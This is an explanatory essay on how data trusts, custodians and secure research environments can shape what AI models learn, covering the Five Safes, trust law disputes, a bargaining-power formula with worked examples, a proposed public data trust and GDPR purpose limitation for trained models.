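# Data trusts and other data stewards as a way to govern what AI models learn

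## What a data steward is and where it can influence a model

A data steward is a body that controls access to data on behalf of others and sets conditions on its use. Health services do this for patients' records, statistics offices for survey and tax returns, and a few charities and trusts for material that people or governments have placed in their care. Researchers who apply to stewards have mostly wanted to count or compare things, and have taken away tables and graphs. A growing number now want to train an AI model. Releasing a model is difficult because other people can copy it, alter it and apply it to patients who were never in the data, years after the steward approved the original project. Stewards therefore have to ask, as they seldom did with tables, whether the limits they set on data carry over to the model, and whether those limits survive once others have changed the model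 and passed it on.

The term "data stewardship" has no settled meaning. *Data Stewardship Decoded* (Verhulst, 2025) lists four: a set of skills, a job inside an organisation, an intermediary organisation, and a set of principles. For AI training, the organisation matters most because it turns down requests and signs contracts. Some of the most important stewards are public bodies that hold the records themselves, rather than pure intermediaries.

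### Trusts, custodians and secure environments

A data trust is a steward whose trustees owe a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty of loyalty, to the people the data or data rights come from. Redhead, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*, describe this duty as the highest obligation one party can owe another. One trust already operating is the PLACE Trust, an endowment trust in the United Kingdom. According to PLACE, the non-profit behind it, the trust stores licensed copies of governments' mapping data, and a trading company licenses those copies to members.

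This example is slightly atypical because the data come from governments rather than individuals. Trusts for personal data are mostly still at the planning stage. Redhead and colleagues report on a pilot study that presented patients with the idea of a trust for family doctors' records. Born in Scotland (2025), a study of pregnant mothers and their babies, tells its participants that a data trust is "a new idea". In 2021 the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, commissioned a survey of 45 people who build or study such projects. GPAI's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* reports that one part of the theory, the trustee, had proved particularly hard to put into practice. A project with "trust" in its name is not necessarily a data trust. The title of Serpentine's *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025), on a British arts institution's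 work with 15 choirs, puts "Trust" in quotation marks, and the subtitle uses "Trusted Data Intermediary" instead.

A data custodian is an organisation, often public, that holds records under statute or contract and decides on requests to use them. One example is NHS England, part of the National Health Service, which took over the role from NHS Digital. In May 2021, NHS Digital announced a plan to collect pseudonymised records from general practices across England. Pseudonymised records have codes in place of names and other direct identifiers, but someone could still link a record to a person. NHS Digital planned to treat patients as having consented unless they opted out. It had the statutory power to demand the records, but Redhead and colleagues recount that more than a million people opted out within a month and NHS Digital postponed the programme.

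A trusted research environment, or TRE, is a secure computing system where approved researchers may analyse data but not take it away. The SAIL Databank in Wales is a long-standing example. (The NHS says "secure data environment" and EU law "secure processing environment".) *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (2022), an interview study of 22 TRE operators, gives the example of a researcher who receives a table with the age, medication and hospital admissions of 5,000 people. She may publish how much less likely people over 60 on a certain drug were to go into hospital with heart problems, but the 5,000 rows stay where they are. Staff inspect every file before it leaves, a step called the output check. A custodian can run a TRE, and a trust could keep its data in one.

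### Where the data trust came from

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, suggested data trusts in *The Guardian* in 2016. A year later, Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti recommended them in a review of the AI industry for the UK government. They wanted to help firms building AI get data that other organisations held, and proposed data trusts as a trusted framework for exchanging it.

Lawrence and the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix then applied the idea to the people whom the data describe. In *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), they observed that each fact a person gives away is trivial, but together these facts form a detailed portrait. They argued that owning the data would not help much. Like a landowner's rights in a river, property in data would be limited by other people's rights, and few people have time to police how their data is later used. Data protection law such as the EU's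 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals rights, but using them takes effort, and one person using them alone changes little. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore proposed pooling these rights. Trustees with a duty of undivided loyalty would exercise them for all the members at once and negotiate terms with whoever wanted the data. There would be many trusts with different aims, and people could choose among them and switch.

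In this design the trustees hold rights created by statute, so the breadth of those rights determines what a trust can do, as Delacroix and Lawrence acknowledge. If the law gives a person no say over a model trained on her records, a trust representing a million such people has more bargaining power but no new right.

### How a model is made and passed on

The AI models discussed here are programs with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, software runs the program on an example from the data, compares its output with the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this with the next example, often millions of times. Given the table of 5,000 patients, a program might take in a patient's age and medication and output a probability of admission. Training would adjust the weights until those probabilities roughly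 fit the recorded admissions.

Once trained, a model can run without the patient records it learned from. Its weights are a file that holds mostly patterns across many patients, though it can also hold traces of individual ones. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and alter the model.

The most common way to alter an existing model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data to change what it knows or does. Fine-tuning usually takes far less data and computing than training a model from scratch. It also allows a steward's data to enter after the initial training. For example, a developer may already have a general model that somebody else trained on text from the internet, and ask only to fine-tune it on hospital records.

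The next stage is release, when the developer may publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model), give them to a few partners, or keep them and let others send in queries (hosted access). Published weights are easy to redistribute. People who have never dealt with the steward can download the model, fine-tune it, post the altered version and build on each other's versions. Someone can also copy much of what a model can do without its weights, by training a new model on its outputs (distillation). After a few such steps, it may be hard to tell whose data a model rests on. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) lists tracing this as an open problem.

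### Four points where a steward can act

A data steward can influence a model at four points: when it admits the data to a project, sets conditions on the training, decides on release, and tries to bind later users.

The simplest way for a steward to influence a model is to decide whether the developer gets the data at all, since the steward holds it and can refuse. The steward can then set conditions on training by specifying which records and columns the developer gets, for what project, and on whose computers. Its position is still strong at this point because the developer still wants the data.

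A steward's control over the release of a model depends on where the model was trained. If it was trained in the steward's own environment, the weights stay there until the steward releases them. If the developer trained it elsewhere on a copy of the data, the steward must rely on the agreement the developer signed. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that technical arrangements, including granting or withholding weights, govern AI alongside licences and norms. Withholding weights has the advantage of working even on people who would ignore a licence.

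Binding later users is the weakest of the four, because the steward has to rely on documents to reach them. For example, the research licence that PLACE (2024) offers its members allows them to use the data only for non-commercial research and forbids them to pass the data on. Members may share "derivative works" for research, meaning products that don't contain the original imagery and can't be used to recover it. The licence does not mention AI models, but a model trained on drone photographs would seem to qualify if no one can extract the photographs from it. The member could then share the model with other researchers, who have signed no agreement with PLACE.

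The choirs show that a steward can have considerable influence at the early points and little at the late ones. The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst composed a songbook for the choirs to record and, according to *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (2024), designed both the music and the recording method to produce training data. The choirs agreed to the training, and the project appointed a data steward and took legal advice on its governance. Yet according to Perry and colleagues, the choirs do not decide who may adapt the model, on what terms it circulates, or what happens to it after the exhibition for which it was made. Across the artists' trusts and cooperatives they examined, Perry and colleagues likewise found that contributors had a say over where files are stored and how they move, often over whether anyone may train on them, but hardly ever over the resulting model. These are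 small arts projects with fewer legal resources than a national health custodian. But at any scale, consent to training does not bring control of the model, and a steward that has secured the first may easily assume it also has the second.

A steward can influence a model at these four points only if the developer has to come to it for data, and much AI training does not work that way. *Terms of Care* (2026) notes that developers routinely scrape or aggregate datasets without consulting anyone. A steward has leverage when its data are hard to get elsewhere, which is one reason so much of the experience with stewards comes from health records.

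### Learning, behaviour and use

The admissions example helps distinguish three things that discussions of "controlling the model" tend to conflate: what a model has learned, how it behaves, and what people use it for.

A model learns whatever training fixes in its weights, for instance that patients over 60 on a certain drug go into hospital less often. Its behaviour is the output it gives for an input, such as a risk score or, for a chatbot, a paragraph of advice or a refusal. Behaviour depends on the weights and on the instructions and filters that an operator adds, and later fine-tuning can change it. Use is what people do with the output. A hospital might use the risk scores to plan its beds, and an insurer might use the same scores from the same model to set premiums.

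Purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one, is mainly about use. But a steward's control over data directly affects only what a model learns, not how the model is used. Much of the difficulty stewards have with AI comes from this gap.

A data steward can indirectly shape a model's behaviour by withholding records, because a model that has never seen data on a subject will often perform poorly on it. However, someone with the model's weights could restore the missing ability by fine-tuning it on data from another source. Controlling how the model is used is harder. A hospital planning beds and an insurer setting premiums need the same prediction, so no selection of training records will produce a model that is good for the hospital and useless to the insurer. To allow one use and prevent the other, the steward needs either a promise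 from whoever runs the model or custody of the model itself.

### The Five Safes

Most British stewards make such decisions using a checklist called the Five Safes, which predates the problem they now apply it to. It began in 2003, when the board of the UK's Office for National Statistics considered a plan for a secure laboratory where academics could analyse confidential data. The plan came with four headings for discussing risk: projects, people, settings and outputs. "Safe data" was added a few years later, and the checklist got its name in the early 2010s. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) reports that all the UK's general-purpose government and academic research data centres for health and social science used it to describe their arrangements, as did statistics offices in countries including Mexico and Norway.

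The table gives the five questions, based on the most widely cited account, *Five Safes* by Desai, Ritchie and Welpton. Its last two columns follow Green and Ritchie's illustration of how one dataset might be released under very different controls.

| Dimension | What the steward has to settle | Open download | Secure facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | None | Application, with human review |
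| Safe people | Will these researchers handle the data properly? | None | Compulsory training |
| Safe settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use? | None | Isolated computing environment |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal something about a person? | None | Staff review every output by hand |
| Safe data | How much could the data themselves reveal? | Full anonymisation | Removal of direct identifiers only |

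Each "safe" is a matter of degree, and a steward can relax one if it strengthens another. The open download has no control over its users, so all the protection has to be in the data. The secure facility can keep rich data because it controls everything else. Desai and colleagues advise taking the questions one at a time and then judging the whole arrangement. Green and Ritchie consider it meaningless for a body to declare itself "Five Safes compliant", as one UK government organisation has.

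The people who designed the framework had statistics in mind. Desai and colleagues word the question about outputs as one about "statistical results", and Ritchie and Tava, in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, give tables of statistics as their example of an output. Green and Ritchie set AI modelling aside as an operational use with different challenges. Checking a table can be quite mechanical. Seven of the 22 operators in the interview study required at least five people behind every cell, and two required ten, which staff can check by counting. A file of model weights, however, is generally too complex for a person to check by hand, as *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) points out.

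The second mismatch is that the "safe outputs" check covers what a file reveals about the people in the data, not how the file is later used. Better checking would not fix this. Green and Ritchie add a question about the next use for cases where the aim of access is to produce data for someone else, but that question is about data, not models. A model that reveals nothing about any of the 5,000 patients could pass the check and still be used to score the insurer's customers.

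## Choosing the steward's legal form and judging its bargaining power

The legal form that a steward's founders choose determines whom it answers to. *Introducing Data Trusts* (2019), a briefing from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, notes that "steward" is not a legal term, so the word creates no duties by itself. Legal form has less influence on the terms a developer will accept, which depend mostly on what the developer could do without the steward's data. A steward with scrupulous trustees but easily replaced records will get very little.

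### Four legal forms

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) compares trusts, cooperatives, and arrangements based on companies or contracts. The table adds the statutory custodian.

| Form | Who owes what to whom | Can it refuse a developer? | Who can sue? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust under trust law | Trustees owe the beneficiaries undivided loyalty | Yes, if it holds the data; less surely if it holds only rights over them | Beneficiaries can sue trustees; trustees can enforce the trust's contracts | Unsettled: grants, public money, members' fees or access fees |
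| Cooperative | Managers act for the members, who own it and vote | Yes, for data the members have pooled | The cooperative can sue on its contracts; members mostly rely on their votes | Income from data, often with grants |
| Company or contract | Directors owe duties to the company; parties owe each other what they signed | Yes, if the agreement reserves that decision | The parties can sue each other; patients usually cannot | Member organisations, access fees or grants |
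| Statutory custodian | A public body owes the duties its statute sets | Yes, within its statute | It can sue on its access agreements; others can challenge its decisions in court | Taxpayers, often with charges to users |

A trust can refuse a use of data more easily if it holds the data themselves than if it holds only people's rights over data that somebody else keeps. Suppose 100,000 patients place their data rights in a trust, and the trustees object when a hospital agrees to let a developer train on its records. The GDPR gives people the right to have data erased and to object to their use, but Delacroix and Lawrence point out that both rights have exceptions. A researcher can keep data whose erasure would seriously impair the study, and can override an objection if the work is a task in the public interest. The hospital might therefore lawfully go ahead despite the trustees' objection.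 If the trust kept the records on its own servers, it could decline to send them.

One article of the GDPR lets people authorise certain non-profit bodies to complain to a regulator and go to court on their behalf, but it does not mention the rights to see, move or erase data. A non-profit trust might therefore find it easier to take a developer to court on its members' behalf than to ask that developer for a copy of their data.

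If the steward is a company, the patients whose records it handles are often neither shareholders nor parties to its contracts. Making the company a charity is a partial remedy. UK Biobank, which holds volunteers' health and genetic data for research, is a limited company whose board members are also charity trustees. They must pursue the charity's purposes, which is not the same as being loyal to each volunteer. Using only a contract, with no company, is more flexible still, but the law firm Mills & Reeve's guide *Structure of a data trust* warns that nobody then manages the data centrally and that the public may lose trust in the arrangement.

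Funding also affects a steward's power to refuse developers. The Ada Lovelace Institute expects a trust that charges for access to come to worry about its own financial performance. Such a steward loses income every time it turns a developer away. A tax-funded custodian can refuse without losing income, but a government that wants a domestic AI industry may press it to grant access.

### The dispute over trust law

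In 2019 the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that works on data sharing, published a legal report it had commissioned from two law firms and Chris Reed, a legal scholar at Queen Mary University of London. They concluded that data cannot form the basis of a legal trust because it cannot be property in the sense that trust law requires. English courts have been reluctant to treat information as property. In *Oxford v Moss*, a 1978 case about an examination paper, the court held that confidential information was not "intangible property".

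In *Data Trusts as an AI Governance Mechanism*, Reed and Ng examined five models the ODI had proposed and found only the contractual and corporate ones likely to be legally suitable. They recommended combining the two, with some regulatory oversight and with audits to reassure consumers about how organisations use the data. Reed had also worked on the ODI's legal report, so the paper extends that report's position rather than independently supporting it.

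Delacroix and Lawrence reply that the objection is wrong about what a trust holds, which is rights rather than the things themselves. If I hold a bank account on trust for you, I hold a right to be paid by the bank. Even with land, the trustee holds the right to the land. English courts have gone further and accepted trusts of contractual rights that their owner could not transfer. On this view, what matters is whether the law gives people rights over data and whether a trustee can use them, not whether data are property.

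The second condition is the difficult one. Ben McFarlane, an Oxford professor of property law, wrote on the Oxford Law Blogs that GDPR rights should be able to be held on trust if people can assign them to a trustee, which he called "a big 'if'". He compared the result to a bond trustee, who deals with one borrower on behalf of many lenders. McFarlane later suggested a way around the problem, which the Ada Lovelace Institute describes. The patient keeps her right instead of assigning it, and declares that she holds it on trust for the data trustee, who gets the benefit of it and must use it according to the trust's terms. This looks sound as trust law, but a hospital or developer that receives a demand from the trustee may well dispute it, and the trust would need money to settle the question in court.

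The case for going to this trouble is that trust law holds the steward to a higher standard. An ordinary duty of care requires only reasonable precautions, but a trustee must avoid conflicts of interest altogether and, if a beneficiary complains, must prove that she acted loyally. Courts can also step in to supervise. The Ada Lovelace Institute considers contracts weaker because an auditor has to trace what people wanted through the wording to what happened, and because much harmful use of data comes from many small transactions that each look innocent. Delacroix and Lawrence use the rule on conflicts of interest against a rival proposal by the American legal scholar Jack Balkin to give technology companies fiduciary duties to their own users. They argue that a company that profits from the data would be like a doctor who earns commission on the drugs she prescribes.

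The Ada Lovelace Institute's working group was not neutral, since Delacroix and Lawrence both belonged to it, but it also included two lawyers from Pinsent Masons, one of the firms behind the ODI's legal report. I think the group's chair, Wendy Hall, explains the dispute best. When she and Pesenti recommended data trusts in 2017, they used the term figuratively, for any trustworthy arrangement between organisations, and others then took it literally. Hospitals and firms that already hold data and want to share them on agreed terms probably need only a company and some contracts. Trust law is worth the trouble when the steward is supposed to represent the patients' interests.

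Even then, the extra loyalty binds only the trustee. A trustee who let a developer train on members' records against the trust's purposes could end up in court, but the developer owes the trust only what it signed, exactly as it would owe a company. (Whether such agreements can reach people who never signed them is a matter for a later section.)

The rights in the trust may not cover the model either. The Ada Lovelace Institute imagines a school whose pupils and parents pool their rights against a company that provides teaching software. The pupils' homework and test answers would be portable, so the trustee could threaten to take them to another provider. But the company could claim that its model's inferences about how each pupil learns best are its own intellectual property. The trustee would have to negotiate over those inferences, and the model itself is even further removed from the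 data the pupils provided.

### The record of the pilots

The Open Data Institute (ODI) piloted its version of a data trust in 2019 in three projects, covering food waste, the illegal wildlife trade, and city data from the Greater London Authority and the borough of Greenwich. The pilots tested a way for organisations to share data, and the ODI states that its data trusts "are not legal trusts". According to Out-Law, Pinsent Masons' legal news service, the ODI called UK trust law "inappropriate" for the purpose and wanted more work on corporate structures. The ODI's chief executive told Tech Monitor that pilots such as the wildlife one needed funding to move to their next phase.

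The Data Trusts Initiative, a research programme, worked on the other version, in which individuals pool their rights. It backed a study of a trust for family doctors' records and the Born in Scotland project. Both projects are still exploratory.

The most thorough attempt to find a working data trust is the 2021 survey for GPAI, and it found none. GPAI had listed six functions of a data trust, such as pooling data, negotiating its use and appointing expert trustees. Of the 22 respondents who were building or running projects, seven said that theirs had all six. The researchers checked these seven and ruled out six: one respondent had not named the project, two projects were not yet active, two were developing technology for other people's trusts, and one preferred not to call itself a data trust. The seventh was Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain data their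 employers hold on them. The researchers found no evidence that it had trustees with fiduciary duties, and the organisation agreed with their assessment.

There seems to be no later count. PLACE, one of the two projects counted as inactive, now has an operating trust, but it works with governments' mapping data. By the strict definition, no trust for personal data appears to have a substantial record of negotiating with AI developers. A looser definition includes more organisations, such as UK Biobank, which the ODI has counted as an example of independent stewardship with fiduciary duties and which would be hard to call a failure.

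Legal uncertainty is one reason for the shortage, but only one of GPAI's respondents reported looking into how trust law might apply to their project, so most can't have got as far as the legal obstacle. A lack of money and members looks more important. Half the projects had 1,000 members or fewer, and most relied on grants, public funding or investment. People normally put an asset in trust because it is already valuable, but one person's data become valuable only when combined with other people's. A new data trust therefore has little to offer its first members, and without members it has no bargaining power.

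The trustee's job is also unattractive. She would need to understand complex data deals, carry personal liability for bad ones, and take no profit beyond her pay, in a profession that does not yet exist. Some experts in GPAI's survey were losing patience with the concept, and one view was that it had become "somewhat of a fantasy".

### Whether trusts would shift power

Some critics fear that data trusts will strengthen companies against individuals, the reverse of their purpose. Porcaro (2021) sums up the idea's appeal as "To build trust, use a trust", and anyone who wants data can use that appeal. In Toronto, Google's affiliate Sidewalk Labs wanted to build sensors and cameras in a neighbourhood it hoped to develop, and it also proposed the "civic data trust" that would govern them and their data. It abandoned the project in 2020, citing economic uncertainty, though GPAI's researchers suspected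 that local opposition mattered more. The Global Solutions Initiative's *Reclaiming data trusts* warns of attempts to "corner the market for legally and publicly acceptable data sharing".

A trust can also have power over its own members. The Ada Lovelace Institute asks how ordinary beneficiaries would notice that a trustee's technically complicated deal was a poor one, and what would happen to people who don't know about data trusts or aren't interested in joining one. Those people may well already have the least bargaining power.

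Delacroix and Lawrence have two replies. First, a trustee with an interest in the data would be in breach of duty, so a company could not act as trustee over data it profits from. This is a good answer to concerns about a company like Sidewalk Labs, provided that the body is legally a trust. Second, members who dislike one trust could switch to another. Having many kinds of trust would also partly answer Marinotti's objection, in *Data types data doubts data trusts*, that "data" covers personal information, trade secrets and AI-generated content, which all need different rules.

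I find the second reply weaker, at least for AI training. A member who switches trusts can take her records with her, but that doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. Dividing people among many trusts also takes away much of each trust's bargaining power.

### What the developer would lose by going without

A steward can impose terms only up to what the developer would lose by going without its data. Call the value that the steward's records would add to the model G, the value that the best substitute would add S, and the price of that substitute P. The most that the steward's terms can cost the developer, counting fees, extra work and lost sales, is then:

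G − (S − P)

If there is no substitute worth buying, the ceiling is simply G.

Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. A developer has a model that predicts hospital admissions with 80% accuracy. Training on the steward's records would raise this to 86%, and each percentage point is worth £1 million to the developer, so G is £6 million. The steward would like to impose three terms:

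- Training must take place in the steward's secure environment, which costs the developer £0.5 million.
- Nobody may use the model to set insurance premiums, which costs £1 million in lost sales.
- The weights must stay with the steward after training, which costs a further £2.5 million.

Together these cost £4 million. Whether the developer accepts them depends on what else it can buy.

| Substitute available (invented figures) | S − P | Ceiling on the cost of terms | Strictest terms the developer accepts |
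|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | £6m | All three, with room for a £2m fee |
| Adds 4 points, costs £1.5m | £2.5m | £3.5m | Secure environment and custody of the weights, but no insurance ban |
| Adds 4 points, costs £0.5m | £3.5m | £2.5m | Secure environment and insurance ban, but no custody |
| Adds 6 points, costs nothing | £6m | £0 | None |

The steward can keep the weights in the second row but not in the third, because somebody else has cut a price. Its records are equally good and its trustees equally loyal in both rows.

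By the same arithmetic, giving members a choice of trusts would probably weaken the trusts' bargaining power. Suppose two trusts each hold half the patients' records, and either half alone would add five of the six points. A developer that has reached a deal with one trust would gain only one more point from the other, so it would pay the second trust at most £1 million. A single trust holding all the records could have bargained for up to £6 million. The developer can also play the two trusts against each other, and whichever holds out for strict terms is likely to be left without a deal.

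A steward may settle for less than the ceiling set by its bargaining power because it negotiates badly, needs the fee or wants the model to exist. It may also seem to get more, because a developer that expects nobody to check will sign nearly anything if it does not intend to comply. A strict contract is therefore poor evidence that the steward has much bargaining power.

### Web text, rare records and Epic's Cosmos

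For ordinary web text, nearly every individual steward is in the bottom row of the table. One newspaper or forum adds very little to a model trained on trillions of words, and there is plenty of similar text elsewhere. A single person is in an even weaker position. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) observe in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* that someone who threatens to withhold her data has effectively no bargaining power, because a few data points are unlikely to affect the model's performance.

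A registry of patients with a rare disease is much closer to the top row, because there may be no comparable records to buy. But the market for a rare disease is also small. If each point of accuracy were worth £50,000 instead of £1 million, the steward's six points would be worth £300,000. The developer would then refuse even to train in the secure environment, which costs £500,000 regardless of the number of patients. Having no substitute gives the steward a large share of the model's value, but that value may still be too small to cover the cost of its conditions. The steward could then relax the conditions, bear some of the cost itself or accept that nobody builds the model, which its patients may not want.

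Common clinical records are different because a commercial vendor may hold millions of them. Epic sells the record-keeping software that many American hospitals use, and pools de-identified records from participating health systems in a database called Cosmos. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler et al., 2025) describes models trained on the histories of 118 million patients from Cosmos. These models predict the next event in a patient's history, such as a diagnosis or a prescription, much as a language model predicts the next word. On 78 tasks, they generally matched or beat models that the researchers had trained separately for each task.

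A steward with a few million ordinary hospital records would have little to offer Epic. It has more to offer a rival developer that cannot access Cosmos, so it can set strict terms with the rival but hardly any with Epic. If Epic licenses out its finished models, though, the rival may not need anyone's records for training. A hospital that sets strict terms for its own archive but contributes to Cosmos is helping to build a substitute for that archive.

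British stewards keep some advantage, since a model trained on data about American patients, drugs and billing habits may do worse in Wales. A developer that wants to sell there would want Welsh records to test the model and probably to fine-tune it. G in the formula is then the improvement that local data makes to the developer's existing model, and this may be worth much less than the whole model. The steward should use that figure to judge its bargaining position before deciding what to demand. Reviewing a request, as NHS England does, comes after this.

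### A public trust for training data

Chan and colleagues propose to overcome the weakness of individual stewards by creating a very large one, a national public data trust. It would scrape the internet, add data from users and from the workers who rate models' answers, and license the collection to commercial developers for a percentage of their revenue. Some of that money could go to artists and others whose work the models draw on. The trust could also set conditions on the model itself, by requiring audits or insisting that developers offer it only through a controlled service. Most stewards have never been in a position to ask for such conditions.

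The trust would need to know that developers were using its data and no others. Chan and colleagues suggest three checks:

1. The trust plants secret pairs of inputs and responses in the data, then queries the finished model to see whether it has learned them.
2. The developer hands over saved copies of the weights from different stages of training, and the trust repeats selected stages to confirm that its data lead from one copy to the next.
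3. The company that supplies the computing power compares a digital fingerprint of the model in service with that of the model the trust checked.

They acknowledge that a developer could train on both the trust's data and its own scraped data and still pass the first check. They do not know whether anyone can plant pairs that developers cannot find and that do not make the model worse. If only the developer ever sees the final weights, the trust can do little to confirm which model is in service.

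The larger difficulty is that a developer could always collect the same web pages itself, since Chan and colleagues consider a ban on scraping infeasible. The trust could then charge only for cleaner data, less legal risk and perhaps a label like the one on Fair Trade coffee. To charge more, it would need a law they propose as one option, under which nobody could train a commercial model on scraped text without the trust's permission. Its bargaining power would come almost entirely from that law rather than from holding the data.

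Developers also have the text they scraped before any such trust existed. A law could forbid them to reuse it, but enforcement would depend on the fragile checks described above. Chan and colleagues also saw a threat in synthetic data, which is training material generated by models. They cited early evidence that it could replace some human feedback and provide much of the benefit of human text, and concluded that it might be best to set up the trust soon. Nobody set one up, and developers now routinely train on synthetic data. It doesn't replace all human writing, since a model cannot reliably report events missing from the information it has been given. But it lowers the value of each additional page of human writing, and therefore the price a trust could charge.

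Chan and colleagues also assumed that open-source developers would stay well behind private companies, so they gave them low priority. The best open-weight models are now only months behind, and most come from Chinese firms that a British or American trust could not easily compel to take a licence.

The proposal has largely been overtaken by events as a way to control access to public web text. It is more promising for data that nobody can scrape, such as the emails and private messages that large technology companies hold. Chan and colleagues consider inviting users to transfer these to the trust, which they fear few would do, or having the government require it. A government requirement would give the trust real bargaining power from its first day, but would also make it a statutory custodian with compulsory powers. NHS Digital's experience with general practice records suggests how people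 might react to that.

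## Writing a purpose limit that reaches the trained model

A steward with enough bargaining power to set terms will usually set a purpose limit. Writing one for data is routine. Writing one that still applies to a trained model after the developer sells it to a third party is much harder, because the law behind ordinary purpose limits may no longer apply.

The philosopher Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Ruschemeier give an example in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*. Psychiatric patients at a public university hospital volunteer their medical records and recordings of their speech because they want better diagnosis and treatment. A research group uses this data to train a model that predicts from a person's voice whether she has depression or an anxiety disorder. Later, a company that screens job applicants gets hold of the model and runs it on recorded interviews. This last step is realistic,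 since one company already offers employers software that recognises depressed applicants by their voices, according to *AI models*, a heise online interview with the two scholars.

### Purpose limitation in the GDPR

Under the GDPR, an organisation may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes. *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* (Funta and Kohlenz, 2026) divides the ban on incompatible further use into two questions: whether the new processing has a different purpose from the original one and, if so, whether it is compatible with the original purpose.

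The answer to the first question depends on how precisely the organisation stated its original purpose. Funta and Kohlenz doubt that "machine learning" is specific enough, because it only names a method and people need to be able to foresee what will happen to their data. They also treat training a model and applying it as legally separate stages, each of which may change the purpose. A shop that collected addresses to deliver parcels changes the purpose if it trains a recommendation system on them. Likewise, if the hospital had recorded its patients' speech only to treat them, training a model would be a new purpose.

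For the second question, the GDPR lists factors to consider:

- the link between the old and new purposes
- the context in which the organisation collected the data
- how sensitive the data are
- what the new use could do to the people concerned
- safeguards such as pseudonymisation

An organisation can skip this test if the person consents to the new purpose or if certain laws authorise it. Reusing data to train AI can pass the test. According to DataGuidance, the French regulator, CNIL, accepts such reuse if the original collection was lawful and the new purpose is compatible. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier complain that the organisation that wants to reuse the data assesses compatibility itself, using rather insubstantial criteria. Even so, reusing the patients' recordings to screen job applicants would do badly on nearly every factor, so the GDPR leads to the right result here for as long as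 it applies.

The GDPR deems further use of data for scientific research compatible with the original purpose if the researchers have suitable safeguards. Researchers can also often rely on broad consent, where participants agree to an area of research rather than a single project. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier accept the reason for these privileges, that the public benefits from research, but they object that a model made under them can then pass to companies that do no research.

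### Where the GDPR stops

The GDPR covers only personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. The patients' purpose limit can therefore lapse in two ways. First, the hospital could anonymise its dataset and share it with an insurer, which could then train its own detector. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier report that UK Biobank shared anonymised datasets with insurance companies. Second, the hospital could train the detector itself and share the weights. The table shows this second route, assuming that the model counts as anonymous.

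| Stage | Whose personal data? | Does the GDPR apply? | Purpose it looks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital records volunteers and trains the model | The patients' | Yes | Better psychiatric diagnosis and treatment |
| The hospital stores or sells the weights | Nobody's | No | None |
| A recruiter runs the model on an interview | The applicant's | Yes | Recruitment |

The GDPR applies again in the last row, but it now protects the applicant. The recruiter needs a legal basis for analysing her voice, but does not have to consider why the patients gave their recordings. The recruiter may ask for her consent, which she can hardly refuse if she wants the job. She could challenge this, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that such violations are hard to prove and rarely reach a court.

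Whether a model is anonymous is therefore an important question, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, answered it in its Opinion 28/2024. According to the EDPB (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if both of these likelihoods are insignificant:

1. that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
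2. that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to

Regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, considering all the means that the developer or somebody else is reasonably likely to use to identify people. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* adds that the organisation responsible for the data must demonstrate anonymity with evidence. The technical tests for anonymity are part of deciding whether a model may leave a secure environment. A small speech model that outputs a single probability might well pass. A chatbot fine-tuned on transcripts of therapy sessions would have more difficulty because it could repeat parts of the transcripts.

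The opinion does not settle which new purposes are acceptable. Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* notes that the Board left out both the compatibility of purposes and "special category" data, which include health data. A health steward needs guidance on both subjects.

A later judgment may make it easier to call a model anonymous. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The case was not about AI, but a recruiter could argue by analogy that a model is anonymous when the recruiter holds it, even if the hospital could still connect the model's outputs to particular patients.

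The anonymity test perversely frees a hospital from the GDPR's purpose limits when it protects its patients well. Once the model's weights are anonymous, the GDPR no longer restricts their sale to a recruiter. If careless training leaves traces of individual patients in the weights, they are still personal data and selling them to a recruiter is probably unlawful.

### Purpose limitation for models

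Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose to close this gap with two rules that would apply whether or not the data or the model is anonymous:

- Nobody may train, use or transfer a model except for the purposes for which its training data were collected.
- Nobody may train a model on a dataset unless they can prove why the data were originally collected, and the training and use of the model follow those purposes.

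The first rule would stop the hospital from selling its depression detector to a recruiter, and the second would stop an insurer from training its own detector on the hospital's anonymised dataset.

The developer would have to state the model's purpose before training and check it against the purpose of the data, even if the data had passed through several hands. It would also have to assess how others could use the model, including in ways it did not intend. If any of these uses were high-risk, the developer would have to register the model with a public authority, which would list it in a public database. The developer would also need the authority's permission before publishing the weights of such a model, and the authority could require hosted access instead. The stated purpose would bind everyone who later used, modified or republished the model.

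For the speech model, the hospital would state a purpose such as "diagnosing and treating psychiatric illness". Its assessment would identify recruitment and insurance as dangerous uses, so the hospital would have to register the model, and the authority might well require hosted access. The recruiter could not use the model, even as a component of a screening system that never displayed a depression score.

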